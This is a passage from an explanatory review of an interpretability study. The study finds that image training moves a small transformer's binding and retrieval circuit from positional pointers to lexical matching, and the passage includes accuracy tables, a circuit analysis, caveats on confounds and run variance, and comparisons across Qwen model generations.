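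### Training that replaces the pointer

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) found that further training made a small model better at retrieval by moving it away from positional pointers. The study began with the observation that models trained on images sometimes beat the text-only models they were built from, even on tasks without images. On one text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B.

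To find out why, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on a two-step task. A prompt might list a red circle and a green triangle, then give the circle label A and the triangle label B. The model has to name the label that goes with "red". Training prompts contained at most eight objects, and they then tested the model on longer lists.

Next they continued training with pictures of the coloured shapes in place of the first list, and later mixed text prompts back in. They also trained some models with filler tokens ("noise") that the models couldn't attend to but that spread the objects over more positions.

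| Training | Accuracy on longer text lists | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with noise | 57.5% | Mostly positional |
| Images, then images and text | 69.5% | Lexical |
| Images and text, then noise | 83.6% | Lexical |

The last column comes from the interchange interventions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed. Buzeta and colleagues call the lexical mechanism "symbolic" because it can also apply to images.

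They then blocked attention between pairs of tokens and used linear probes to trace what information each token held. In the text-only model, the circuit works like this:

1. "Red" in the question attends to "red" in the first list and copies its place. The final token copies that place from the question, which gives it a pointer.
2. "Circle" in the second list attends to "circle" in the first list and copies its place. The label A, which comes next, copies the place from "circle", which gives it an address.
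3. The final token attends to the label whose address matches the pointer.

This is a positional pointer in the strict sense, with both the pointer and the address coming from the first list. The probes decoded positions at the relevant tokens but could not decode the colour at "circle". The model seems to solve the task without recording that the circle is red. Longer lists include positions the model hasn't learned to use, and accuracy falls.

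After image training, "circle" in the first list did contain its colour. In some runs, the model copied "red" to the second "circle" and then to label A, so the final token could attend to the label marked "red". In other runs, "red" in the question retrieved the word "circle", and the final token attended to the label marked with that shape. Both versions match on identity instead of position. The training had therefore changed the mechanism, both in which attention routes mattered and in what information they carried. This is a counterexample to the claim that further training only enhances what a model already does.

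Buzeta and colleagues hypothesise that images cause the change because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, which makes its position useless as a guide. Their training procedure allows other explanations. According to the appendix, the models trained on images had first gone through noise training and training on a simpler task, naming the shape that goes with a colour or the colour that goes with a shape. That task directly rewards a model for linking colours to shapes, and the text-only baseline wasn't trained on it. The change could be partly due to this extra training.

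The accuracy figures also vary a good deal between runs. The standard errors are 6.8 points for text with noise and 3.3 for images and text. If we treat the runs as independent, the 12-point gap between them is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The gap between text-only training and training with images is much more certain.

Evidence from large models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The researchers compared how strongly the lexical and positional mechanisms affected the answer in three generations of Qwen models, using the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

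| Generation | Lexical-to-positional ratio, text model | Same ratio, vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

All three text models already relied more on words than on position in this test, so image training didn't switch them from one mechanism to the other. The change was small except in Qwen 3, where the vision model also had its largest advantage in retrieval. The researchers used the models as released, so any other difference between a text model and its vision counterpart, such as extra text training, could have contributed to these shifts.
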